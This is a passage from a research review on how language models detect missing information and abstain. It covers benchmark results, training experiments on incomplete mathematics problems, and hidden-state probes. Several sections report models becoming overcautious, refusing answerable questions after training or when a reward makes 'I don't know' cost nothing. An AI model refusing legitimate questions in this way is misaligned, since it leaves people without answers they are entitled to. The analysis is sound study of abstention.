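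The way researchers remove information can matter more than the subject. On altered problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, o1 had an abstention recall of 95% in the tests by Kirichenko and colleagues and 56% in those by Fan and colleagues. Kirichenko's team removed everything before the final question, leaving something like "How many are left?", while Fan's team deleted a single number from an otherwise intact story. The teams also used different judges, and Kirichenko's team counts some answers with caveats as abstentions, so the deletion method doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the 39-point gap is larger than the gap between many subjects.

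Removing text automatically can also produce wrong labels. If a question can still be answered without the removed text, a model that answers it correctly counts as having failed to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped one candidate dataset because many of its questions were answerable without their context. Some such questions may remain in the datasets they kept.

Multiple choice seems to make abstention harder. Across the datasets whose format Kirichenko and colleagues list, Llama 3.1 8B's recall in the repeat run averages about 73% for open questions and 55% for multiple choice. The datasets also differ in subject, so this is only suggestive, but one of their examples shows how a list of options, which implies that one is right, can lead a model to answer anyway. The question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall, without giving the ladder's length or the speed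 of its base. In its reasoning, s1.1 identifies the missing length, tries several values for it, considers working backwards from the four options, and finally chooses 6√2 metres per second.

A test with no option to abstain can make a model look much less able to recognise missing data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude models answered multiple-choice questions by analysing scientific data. When the researchers withdrew the data, Claude Opus 5.5 still gave the expected answer in 85% of runs. When they also added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", that fell to 37%, and the model chose the new option in 59% of runs. It never chose that option when the data were intact.

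Instructions have a similar effect and can reverse a comparison between models. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran AbstentionBench on a 14-billion-parameter model before and after ordinary training in mathematics, both with and without an instruction about abstaining.

| | Told about abstaining | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Before mathematics training | 59.5% | 38.7% |
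| After mathematics training | 49.9% | 45.2% |

Training in mathematics appears to reduce recall by about 10 points with the instruction and raise it by 6.5 points without it. Before this training, the model had learned only to predict text, so it isn't directly comparable to the chat models in AbstentionBench. But the result is a reason to be careful with claims that reasoning training "harms abstention" unless they specify the instructions.

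Researchers don't agree on how to sort the questions. In one item from the BBQ dataset, a counsellor advises Betty and James, and the question is which of them wants to study science. Kirichenko and colleagues list BBQ under missing context, while *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to represent unclear intentions. A comparison between types of missing information could therefore come out differently depending on how the questions are sorted, even with the same questions and replies.

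### Newer models

Pan and colleagues also tested three leading models from late 2025 on parts of AbstentionBench. The table gives the models' abstention recall on four of the six sets.

| Model | Incomplete mathematics (UMWP) | False premises | Answers that may have changed | Betty and James (BBQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 56% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 59% | 36% | 84% |
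| Gemini 3 | 62% | 67% | 20% | 96% |

None of the three models abstained on a complete mathematics problem, so their only abstention errors in mathematics were answering incomplete problems. They scored nearly the same on incomplete mathematics problems but very differently on questions whose answers may have changed, so the mathematics scores would not have predicted the others. The samples are small, though. The mathematics percentages are consistent with a set of 53 incomplete problems, which would make GPT-5.2's lead three problems. The comparison doesn't include MediQ.

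Other results from 2026 are mixed. In May, Gu and colleagues reported that strong open and commercial models abstained on only 19 to 41% of questions with missing information, although they solved most of the complete ones. In November, *SAGE-QA* reported much better results on reading passages. Frontier models, including versions of Claude and Gemini, wrongly answered only 9 to 11% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, while open models without special training wrongly answered 29 to 51%.

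Models have also become better at declining to answer when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a test of factual recall on which Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But that test is about how models handle gaps in their own knowledge, so it is weak evidence about how well they spot missing premises.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), the most useful recent test for interpreting all these scores, tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions in Arctic science with an option to abstain, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one and asked again. With the correct answer available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while the Claude models abstained 36 to 49% of the time and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the correct answer raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the change wasn't statistically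 significant for six of the eight models.

Astra abstained on 74% of questions when the correct answer was removed, but it would have abstained on most of them even with the correct answer listed. Some of that caution may be justified, since a model that doesn't know the answer is right to abstain even when the answer is on the list. A missing option also isn't quite the same as a missing premise. Even so, the test shows that recall can mostly measure how readily a model abstains and depend very little on whether it notices that something is missing.

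### Why a correlation wouldn't establish transfer

Even if a large, well-designed study found a strong correlation between models' recall on incomplete mathematics and their recall on incomplete medical cases, this wouldn't show that the first skill had produced the second.

General caution alone could produce the correlation. If three models abstain on 10%, 40% and 70% of questions, regardless of whether the questions are complete, their recall will be 10%, 40% and 70% in both mathematics and medicine. The correlation is then perfect, even though none of the models can detect missing information in either subject. Subtracting each model's false abstention rate from its recall would give all three a score of zero, but few comparisons across subjects report both rates for each dataset.

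Subtracting false abstentions does not remove other common causes. Models differ in size, training text and how their developers trained them to talk to users, and any of these could improve abstention in two subjects at once. For example, Pan and colleagues gave the same extra training to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Afterwards Qwen caught 98% of incomplete mathematics problems and 90% of false premises, while Llama caught 64% and 47%. This doesn't show that Qwen's skill with incomplete problems helps it with false premises, because the two models come from different companies and differ in nearly all their earlier training. Qwen was also more inclined to abstain when it shouldn't, with 9% of its abstentions in mathematics falling on answerable problems, against 1% for Llama.

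Leaked test questions could have the same effect. Kirichenko and colleagues note that Tülu's training data include examples from CoCoNot, one of the collections they test on. If a developer trained a model on practice questions from several subjects, its scores would rise in all of them even if no skill carried over from one to another.

A weak correlation wouldn't rule out transfer either. If nearly every model scores close to zero on MediQ, the scores hardly vary, so a correlation would be hard to detect. Practice in mathematics might also help a great deal with open-ended medical questions but not at all with multiple-choice ones, where a model may assume that one of the four options must be right.

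Following one model through its training is more informative, because differences between developers can't explain the changes. During Tülu's first stage of fine-tuning, abstention fell sharply on questions with missing context but generally improved on other kinds of question. This suggests that a model can get better at abstaining on one kind of question while getting worse on another. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples with missing context. But Tülu's training changed many things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of practice on incomplete mathematics problems. Isolating it would require training one copy of a model on incomplete problems and another on the same number of complete ones, then testing both on medical questions that neither had seen.

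## What happens when models are trained on incomplete mathematics

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran an experiment similar to the one just described, but with general-knowledge questions instead of medical ones. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of the same model on competition mathematics. They trained one copy only on solvable problems and another on the same number of problems, a tenth of which had no answer. Apart from chance, any later difference between the copies must come from that tenth.

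### Replacing one problem in ten

Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn solvable problems into unanswerable ones. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and then erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the numbers must have run from 1 to 69 and the erased one must be 7. Without the words "starting from 1", other answers are possible, such as 37 erased from the numbers 27 to 44. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained on unanswerable problems wrote that the first number and the total count were unknown, and answered "I don't know".

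Deleting a fact was only one of five ways o3-mini made problems unanswerable. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87% of the changes correct, so roughly one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems was defective.

The reward was one point for a correct answer to a solvable problem, one point for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. The table shows abstention recall after training without and with the unanswerable problems.

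| Model | Unanswerable competition problems | Unanswerable word problems | Unanswerable factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The first three models lost some accuracy on solvable mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B went from 90% to 88% on school problems and from 55% to 47% on a small set of competition problems, but stayed at 70% on another, larger set. The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely learned to abstain. But when Shi and colleagues made 30% of its training problems unanswerable, its average recall reached about 90%, so it seems to have needed more unanswerable examples. Raising the share further made the larger models less accurate on solvable problems. With half the training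 problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on them fell from about 55% to 45%.

### Detection or caution?

The last column of the table is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. These models had practised abstaining only on mathematics, and Shi and colleagues conclude that they learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But the factual questions in the test were all *unanswerable*, so a model that had stopped answering factual questions altogether would have scored 100%.

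The questions come from SelfAware, a collection that also contains 2,337 answerable questions that could have served as a control. The unanswerable ones, such as where all the aliens are located, mostly concern speculation, philosophy, taste or unsettled science, and nobody has removed a fact from them. A model could do well by recognising such topics, which wouldn't help it notice that a blood test is missing from a patient's notes.

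Much of the gain on these questions may also come from preserving the model's existing tendency to abstain. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SelfAware without any extra training, and it abstained on 71% of the unanswerable questions. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the same model abstained on 9% after ordinary mathematics training and 99% after training that included unanswerable problems. The two teams used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary training had suppressed this tendency. On the word problems, however, the model abstained on 30% before any of this training, 8% after ordinary training and 85% after mixed training, so practice took it well beyond its starting point.

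The reward used by Shi and colleagues is another reason to suspect that training made the model more reluctant to answer in general. An unnecessary "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that expects to get a problem wrong loses nothing by abstaining. Liang and colleagues tested this effect by training a 3-billion-parameter model with different penalties for abstaining on answerable questions. With no penalty, the model abstained on 82% of unanswerable questions and 36% of answerable ones. A one-point penalty reduced these rates to 68% and 20%. Some of the model's correct abstentions without the penalty therefore came from a general reluctance to answer.

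Li and colleagues come closest to supplying the missing control. They trained models on about 23,000 unanswerable problems from Shi and colleagues' collection, mixed with 57,000 solvable ones, and then with ordinary reinforcement learning in mathematics. They tested the models on AbstentionBench, which includes answerable questions. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 68% of the answerable questions correctly when the instructions mentioned abstaining, and 77% when they didn't. A model of the same size trained with Li and colleagues' own method scored 84% and 85%. The model trained on unanswerable problems did better on their combined measure of abstention, but it also abstained on many questions it should have answered.

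The paper's own method, cognitive pairwise training, doesn't use unanswerable questions. The model reads two attempts at the same mathematics problem and learns to judge which reasoning is more trustworthy. After this and the usual mathematics training, the 14-billion-parameter model's abstention recall on AbstentionBench was 52% without any instruction about abstaining, compared with 45% after the usual training alone. The improvement is small, but the model didn't become noticeably more cautious, since the share of its abstentions that were correct stayed at about 93%. Training on a larger number of ordinary solved problems also raised recall to 50%, so most of the benefit may not depend on comparing solutions.

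Li and colleagues also took a 4-billion-parameter model already trained on mathematics and trained it further, using reinforcement learning on a mixture of answerable, incomplete and false-premise questions. Its recall rose from 63% to 72% when the instructions mentioned abstaining. The abstention rates and the share of abstentions that were correct imply that the model abstained on about eight more of every 100 test questions than before, and that about four of those eight were answerable. Without the instruction, it abstained on about three more, of which one was answerable. The training improved recall in both cases, but a good part of the improvement came from the model becoming more willing to abstain in general.

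### Judging before solving

Gu and colleagues tried to separate noticing a gap from acting on it. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists the given facts, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it has to stop reasoning and write what is missing. For Ana's pencils, it would list the three boxes and the five pencils she gave away, note that the number in each box is unknown, and stop.

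Training has two stages. First, the model imitates 1,091 examples in this format, which GPT-5.2 wrote. Then it practises by reinforcement learning, mainly on the incomplete and complete mathematics problems that Fan and colleagues had assembled. A reply earns one point for following the format and another if the final answer is consistent with the judgement. If it meets both conditions, it can also gain or lose a point for its treatment of the question:

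| | Incomplete question | Complete question |
|---|---|---|
| Judges it unanswerable and abstains | 3 | 1 |
| Judges it answerable and gives a correct answer | – | 3 |
| Judges it answerable and gives an unsupported or wrong answer | 2 | 2 |

The reward also includes an adjustment of up to a tenth of a point for length. It favours shorter reasoning when the model wrongly answers an incomplete question, and longer reasoning when it fails on a complete one. Unlike the reward in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, this reward scores needless abstention lower than a wrong answer.

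Gu and colleagues measured detection by having a language model read each reply, including the reasoning, and decide whether the tested model had recognised that information was missing. A second check determined whether the final answer was an abstention. Five people trained in computer science labelled 300 replies for each task, and the automatic judgements agreed with theirs about 96% of the time. The table gives the results on incomplete questions for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, two open reasoning models.

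| | DeepSeek: noticed | DeepSeek: abstained | Qwen: noticed | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Instructions only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

Before Judge-Then-Solve training, each model abstained on only about 40% of the questions where it had detected missing information. Afterward, each abstained on over 99% of such questions.

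It is less clear whether the training also taught the models to find more gaps. Qwen noticed 72.8% of gaps when Gu and colleagues only told it to check for missing information, and 72.9% after Judge-Then-Solve, so the training seems to have changed only what Qwen did after noticing a gap. A version of Qwen that had supervised training and reinforcement learning but didn't use the judging format noticed 78%. DeepSeek noticed far more gaps after Judge-Then-Solve than with instructions alone. Some of that improvement may come from the model writing down more of what it notices, since it has to list missing facts. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, so they couldn't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

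After training, the models stopped answering some complete questions. Both DeepSeek and Qwen had answered all of them before, but DeepSeek answered 92.4% afterwards and Qwen 94.7%. DeepSeek's accuracy also fell, from 91.8% to 86.8%. The real loss is probably larger, because Gu and colleagues seem to count accuracy only among the questions a model answers. (One version of Qwen answered 77% of the complete questions but has a listed accuracy of 89%, which would otherwise be impossible.) On that reading, the share of complete questions that DeepSeek answered correctly fell from about 92% to 80%. The instruction to check for missing information caused a much smaller loss, since DeepSeek still answered 99.6% of complete questions with it.

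That version of Qwen had been through only the first stage, in which it imitated about a thousand examples. This was enough to make it abstain on nearly a quarter of the questions that had no missing information. Reinforcement learning then brought its answer rate back above 94%. The model evidently learned to abstain in the first stage, but learned when to do so only during reinforcement learning.

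### Rewarding a model for stopping

A fixed format isn't the only way to make a model act on a gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues reward it for stopping once it has noticed one. They call their reward SURE, short for sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency. If the reasoning has n sentences and the kth is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

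Suppose a model writes 20 sentences about Ana's pencils, mentions the missing box size in the fifth, and then abstains at the end. It earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375, or 0.625. If it had stopped after the fifth sentence, it would have earned 1. The last term is zero if the reasoning never mentions a gap, so a model that guesses without noticing one earns 0.5. A model that notices the gap early but writes 15 more sentences therefore earns only 0.125 more than one that misses it.

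Across four small reasoning models, abstention recall rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points, accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points, and reasoning became 44% shorter. Models that Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded only for the right final reply also improved, so models can learn to abstain without a penalty for extra reasoning. The penalty may still reduce over-caution. On AbstentionBench questions that were subjective or had false premises, the simpler reward raised recall from 46% to 73%, but accuracy on their answerable counterparts fell from 64% to 56%. With SURE, recall rose only to 61%, but accuracy was 66%.

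These results don't show transfer between subjects, because Tsvilodub and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same two collections, QuestBench and AbstentionBench. The test questions were new but had the same kinds of gap as the training questions. The researchers also told the models, in both training and the main tests, that information might be missing.

### One example in the prompt

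Given the effect of instructions, training may mainly teach a model that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. Liang and colleagues provide good evidence on this because they compared several versions of one 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on questions from eight fields.

Their full method has two stages. The model first imitates 4,600 worked examples from many fields, including medicine, and then trains with reinforcement learning on solvable and unanswerable mathematics problems. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" alone earns 0.3 points. The model gets another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is wrong. A separate small model checks the explanation against a reference. For example, if a problem leaves out how many pencils are in a box, a model that replies "I don't know how many pencils are in a box" earns more than one that asks what the pencils cost.

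| Version of the model | Abstention recall | False abstention | Abstained and correctly explained why |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 0.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 44.4% |
| Worked examples from many fields only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 65.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 68.1% | 20.4% | 55.1% |

For the second row, Liang and colleagues put five examples from the mathematics training set before each question, only one of which was unanswerable. Recall across the eight fields rose from about 9% to 59% with no change to the model's internal settings. The model must already have been able to recognise many of these questions as unanswerable and needed only to be shown how to respond.

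But before training, the model already said "I don't know" to 18.8% of the *answerable* questions, twice the rate for unanswerable ones. The example seems to have taught it which questions call for that reply.

### Training on mathematics alone

The fourth row of the table is the best evidence of transfer in any of these studies, although Liang and colleagues included it only to show what the first stage contributes. This version of the model had learned to abstain only through training on mathematics. Its recall rose from 9.4% to 65.1% while its false abstention rate fell from 18.8% to 12.5%, whereas a general increase in caution would have raised both.

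The improvement can't all have come from mathematics, although Liang and colleagues don't break this version's results down by field. Judging from how they built the test, about 30% of its questions were mathematical. Even if the model had abstained on every unanswerable mathematics problem, it would still have had to abstain on nearly half of the other unanswerable questions to reach 65.1% overall. Before training, it had abstained on about 11% of those other questions. By the same reasoning, its false abstention rate outside mathematics fell from about 26% to 18% or less.

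This is good evidence that practising on mathematics can improve abstention in other subjects, but not that the model learned to find missing facts. It correctly explained the problem in only about one in eight of its abstentions (8.5 out of 65.1), compared with three in four for the version with five examples in its prompt. Perhaps it could detect that something was missing but hadn't learned to name it. The test also included questions that were unanswerable for other reasons, such as a strange premise or a speculative topic, so the model may have relied on those signs instead.

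Training only on answerable problems didn't teach the model to recognise unanswerable ones. When Liang and colleagues removed the unanswerable examples from training, accuracy on answerable questions rose to 67.5%, but abstention recall was only 4.4%.

### How many of these tests involve an untrained field?

To test whether abstaining transfers from mathematics to medicine, researchers need a model that has been trained to abstain on mathematics but not on medicine. They also need separate medical results for complete and incomplete questions. The table compares the experiments.

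| Experiment | Fields in which the model practised abstaining | Fields tested outside mathematics | Answerable questions in those fields? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Mathematics | General knowledge | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Mainly mathematics | History, science and medicine | Yes, but pooled |
| Liang and colleagues, both stages | Many, including medicine | Seven, including medicine | Yes |
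| Liang and colleagues, mathematics only | Mathematics | Seven, including medicine | Yes, but pooled |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | The same fields as in the test | Many | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, with unanswerable mathematics | Mathematics | Many | Yes, but pooled |

The only separate medical results come from the full version of Liang and colleagues' model. Its abstention recall on medical questions rose from 0% to 53%, and its false abstention rate rose from 5% to 11%. Accuracy on the complete questions rose from 39% to 43%. However, the first stage of training included questions from the same medical collection, MediQ, and the improvement could have come entirely from those.

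Gu and colleagues' models hadn't been trained on medicine, but the published results combine MediQ's medical questions with mathematics, history and science, so a large gain in mathematics could hide a small gain in medicine, or none. Even from separate results, we might learn little about whether the models can spot subtler clinical gaps, because MediQ's questions can leave out several important details at once. In one that Liang and colleagues discuss, a 67-year-old woman has worsening loss of vision, but the question omits how it began, which part of her vision is affected and what the examination found. Shi and colleagues say that whether the benefits of their training extend to clinical decisions and legal questions still needs to be tested.

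Liang and colleagues' full model was also tested on Abstain-QA, whose questions it had never seen. On questions about well-known and obscure facts, recall rose from 36% to 61% while false abstention rose from 9% to 12%. On questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, recall rose by six points and false abstention by nearly four, so most of that change looks like caution. On exam questions from many school and university subjects, recall didn't improve. The same training therefore helped with some unfamiliar questions and not others.

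A similar test gave Li and colleagues' models 458 questions with passages from several sources. The right response was to abstain if the sources were in unresolved conflict. None of the models had trained on such questions. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, further training on answerable, incomplete and false-premise questions raised abstention on the conflicting cases from 32% to 39%. Accuracy when the sources agreed fell by only about one point, to 76%, so the model hadn't become much more cautious overall. But before any mathematics training, it had abstained on 42% of the conflicting cases, so the further training reversed only part of the drop caused by the earlier training.

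### Skill, caution or a form of words

A model trained on incomplete mathematics might abstain more in other subjects for three main reasons. It may have learned a general way to detect missing information. It may have become less likely to answer questions of any kind. Or it may have learned that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply and begun to use it for gaps it could already detect.

Caution explains part of the effect in nearly every experiment, but it can't explain why the model that Liang and colleagues trained only on mathematics abstained less on answerable questions than it had before that training.

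The third explanation fits more of the evidence. A single unanswerable example in a prompt changed a model's behaviour in eight fields. Judge-Then-Solve made Qwen act on gaps, but Qwen noticed no more of them than it did when given instructions. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, models that had already learned to follow instructions often reached high levels of abstention within the first 50 training steps. Learning that fast is easier to explain if the models were redirecting an existing ability than if they were building a new one. Redirecting an existing ability may be enough for someone who wants a more reliable chatbot, because a doctor gains little from a model that notices a gap but ignores it.

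The limitation is more serious if the model couldn't detect the gap to begin with, because a model that doesn't know which blood test matters won't benefit from greater willingness to say that one is missing. DeepSeek's improved detection after Judge-Then-Solve is the best sign that training can improve this ability, but Gu and colleagues measured it on a mixture that included mathematics. A new, general detection skill is therefore possible, but it is the least well supported of the three explanations.

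### A better test

None of these experiments includes all the controls needed to distinguish between these explanations. Every stage of abstention training would have to exclude the target field, including any worked examples at the start. The test should include both complete and incomplete medical cases, as well as cases where the missing fact makes no difference, to catch a model that objects whenever something is unstated.

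Researchers would also need to compare the model trained on incomplete problems with two others. The first would be trained on the same number of complete problems, as in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. The second would be trained to answer "I don't know" equally often, but on randomly chosen problems, so that it learned the reply but not when to use it. If the second model did as well on the medical cases as the model trained on incomplete problems, then training on real gaps would have taught only a way of replying. Researchers should test each model with and without a hint that information may be missing, and with a few examples in the prompt, since those alone can produce most of the improvement.

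Researchers should also require the model to name the missing fact. A model might answer "I don't know" because of caution or the tone of the question, but it is unlikely to ask for the right blood test by luck. Finally, researchers should train each version several times, because a difference of a few points between single runs may be due to chance.

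## Whether models represent missing information in the same way across fields

Researchers often can't tell from a model's replies whether it has detected missing information or just become more cautious, so some look at its internal activity instead. If similar activity appeared when a word problem lacked a number and when a patient's notes lacked a blood test, that would be some reason to expect practice on word problems to help with patient notes.

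### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. Kamiński and colleagues build a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from these numbers, in four steps:

1. They run answerable and unanswerable questions through the model and record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model has written anything.
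2. They fit a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The fitting procedure looks for weights that give unanswerable questions high scores and answerable ones low scores.
3. They freeze the weights.
4. They use the frozen probe to score questions from a different collection.

They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. Suppose two unanswerable questions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two answerable ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The unanswerable question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to give answerable questions the higher scores.

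AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks cases. A probe could rank medical cases perfectly but score all of them higher than any mathematics problem. A cut-off chosen on mathematics would then flag every medical case as incomplete.

### Which transfers succeed

Kamiński and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. They used six collections of about 600 questions, half of them unanswerable. UMWP and SUM, which was introduced in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, contain mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue ask about passages that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware and KUQ are ones that nobody can answer. None of the six collections is medical or legal.

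| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Any collection | New questions from the same collection (average) | 0.94–0.98 |
| Either mathematics collection | The other one | 0.77–0.97 |
| Either passage collection | The other one | 0.77–0.90 |
| Mathematics or SQuAD 2.0 | The other one | 0.38–0.94 |
| Mathematics or MuSiQue | The other one | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware | SUM | 0.46–0.57 |
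| KUQ | SUM | 0.45–0.74 |

Probes transferred well between collections of the same kind. Some transfers between mathematics and passages worked very well, while others failed completely. These transfers matter more for medicine and law, where information is also usually missing from a written account.

The result also depends on which layer the probe reads. When Kamiński and colleagues chose one layer per model to suit four of the collections, transfer between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. When they chose again using all six collections, the layer changed in three models and the lowest value fell to 0.38.

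The lowest value, 0.17, means that the probe ranked the answerable question above the unanswerable one in 83% of pairs. Chance would give 50%, so the activity it measured was related to missing information in both fields, but in opposite directions.

### Reading the words instead of the gap

A probe may succeed by picking up vocabulary. To test this, Kamiński and colleagues trained a classifier that uses only the words in a question, with more weight on rare ones. It scored 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue, far below the probes, so the mathematics and passage probes must rely on more than vocabulary. Both datasets pair each answerable item with a nearly identical unanswerable one, so the words alone reveal little about whether an item is answerable. The score on SUM is probably as low as 0.24 because a problem's near-copy in the training data has the opposite label.

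The word classifier scored 0.94 on SelfAware and KUQ, and about 0.9 when trained on one and tested on the other. Both datasets take their answerable questions from trivia collections and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere, and a question like "Did we invent math or discover it?" doesn't sound like trivia. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden state that the words could predict, the SelfAware probe's AUROC on SUM rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the six models. The style of the questions therefore caused some of the failed transfer, and the researchers leave open whether models represent unknowable questions separately from incomplete ones.

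*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives another example of this problem. Suppose a test combines easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training ended. The model gets most of the first group right and most of the second wrong, so a probe meant to detect correct answers can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper recommends comparing every probe with a classifier given only features such as the year, subject, length and keywords. A medical probe would need the same check, because deleting a sentence from a patient's notes also shortens them, and the probe might be detecting only the change in length.

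### When the facts arrive one at a time

Patients and clients rarely give all the facts at once. Kamiński and colleagues therefore wrote 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece, and labelled each of the 1,661 turns by whether the model could answer yet. In one, the user wants to know how much money a muffin sale will raise. The user has six trays, each tray holds 12 muffins, each muffin sells for $2, and the user will give away a quarter of the muffins first. Calculating the answer, $108, requires all four facts.

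This test was run on the four smaller models, and probes trained on single questions did badly. In three of the models, their AUROC at the middle and late layers was between 0.20 and 0.55. The probes also classified the information as sufficient one or two turns too early in 74 to 98% of conversations.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, but so did a rule based only on each turn's position in the conversation. Among turns at the same position, these probes averaged about 0.80 and the word classifier 0.79. The information could be decoded, but the probes seem to have added little to what the users' words already showed.

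Kamiński and colleagues also used these probes to decide when the model should ask a question. In the muffin conversation, the estimated chance that something was missing was 99.5% after the first fact and 79% after the second, and the model asked a useful question each time. The estimate fell to 35% after the third fact, so the model answered $144, then corrected this to $108 when the user mentioned the donation. Across all conversations, 74 to 88% of the turns flagged by the probe lacked information, compared with 54 to 58% of randomly chosen turns. Yet final answers improved significantly in only two of the four models and got worse in one. Perfect detection would have raised the success rate by at most another eight percentage points, so the larger problem was how the models used the replies.

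The researchers tested single questions with probes trained on other kinds of question, and the cut-off for flagging a question transferred badly. In the two models they examined, the probes flagged 94 to 99% of mathematics problems and no SQuAD questions. A one-line instruction to abstain when necessary worked better than the probe in all four models.

### Two reasons to hold back

A model may also have reason to abstain when no information is missing but it is likely to answer wrongly. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) examined whether one signal covers both cases. Wagner gave questions from the SelfAware dataset to five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, then compared each model's confidence in its answer with the score from a probe trained to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Confidence was measured by the probability the model assigned to the words it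 wrote. The table shows the average scores for the smallest model, on a standardised scale.

| Question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, and the model was right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, but the model was wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from the rest but barely distinguishes wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The probe detects unanswerable questions but barely separates right answers from wrong ones. The other models showed much the same pattern. Even a classifier trained on the confidence measures detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the probe.

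Wagner retrained the probe without any questions the model had got wrong, and it still grouped those questions with the answerable ones. This suggests that the pattern did not come from the original training labels, which put right and wrong answers in the same "answerable" group.

The 0.97 to 0.99 is less impressive given that a word classifier scores 0.87 on SelfAware. Wagner therefore also used CREPE, a collection of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption. There the word classifier scored 0.59, the confidence measures 0.50 to 0.58 and the probe 0.69 to 0.73. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE. The signals for confidence and answerability are still distinct, but the answerability signal is much weaker when the wording gives fewer clues. Neither collection consists of questions with a deleted fact, so applying this result to missing premises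 is an extrapolation.

Wagner also tested answering only when both scores are high enough. The aim was to keep as many right answers as possible while answering at most 15% of unanswerable questions and giving at most half of the wrong answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the test contained only 16 right answers. This policy kept 12 of them (75%), a cut-off on confidence alone kept 5 (31%), and blending the two scores into one kept 13.

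The probe also helped with false assumptions. When Wagner instructed Llama to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the questions that had one and 57% of those that didn't. He then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspicious, and the figures fell to 42% and 14%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%, although the model missed more than half of the false assumptions.

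### A medical probe that works on law

Researchers have applied one probe from medicine directly to law. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the probe, called PULSE, to detect factual errors in a model's reasoning, such as a false claim about how blood flows in the leg. PULSE measures how sharply the hidden state changes from one layer to the next while the model writes a step. These changes tend to be more erratic when the step contains an error. If PULSE flags a step, the system looks up relevant facts and the model rewrites the step.

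Zhao and colleagues trained PULSE on 1,173 medical questions. On new medical questions, it detected faulty steps with an AUROC of about 0.75. They then used it unchanged on 1,101 multiple-choice law questions with the model Qwen2.5-7B.

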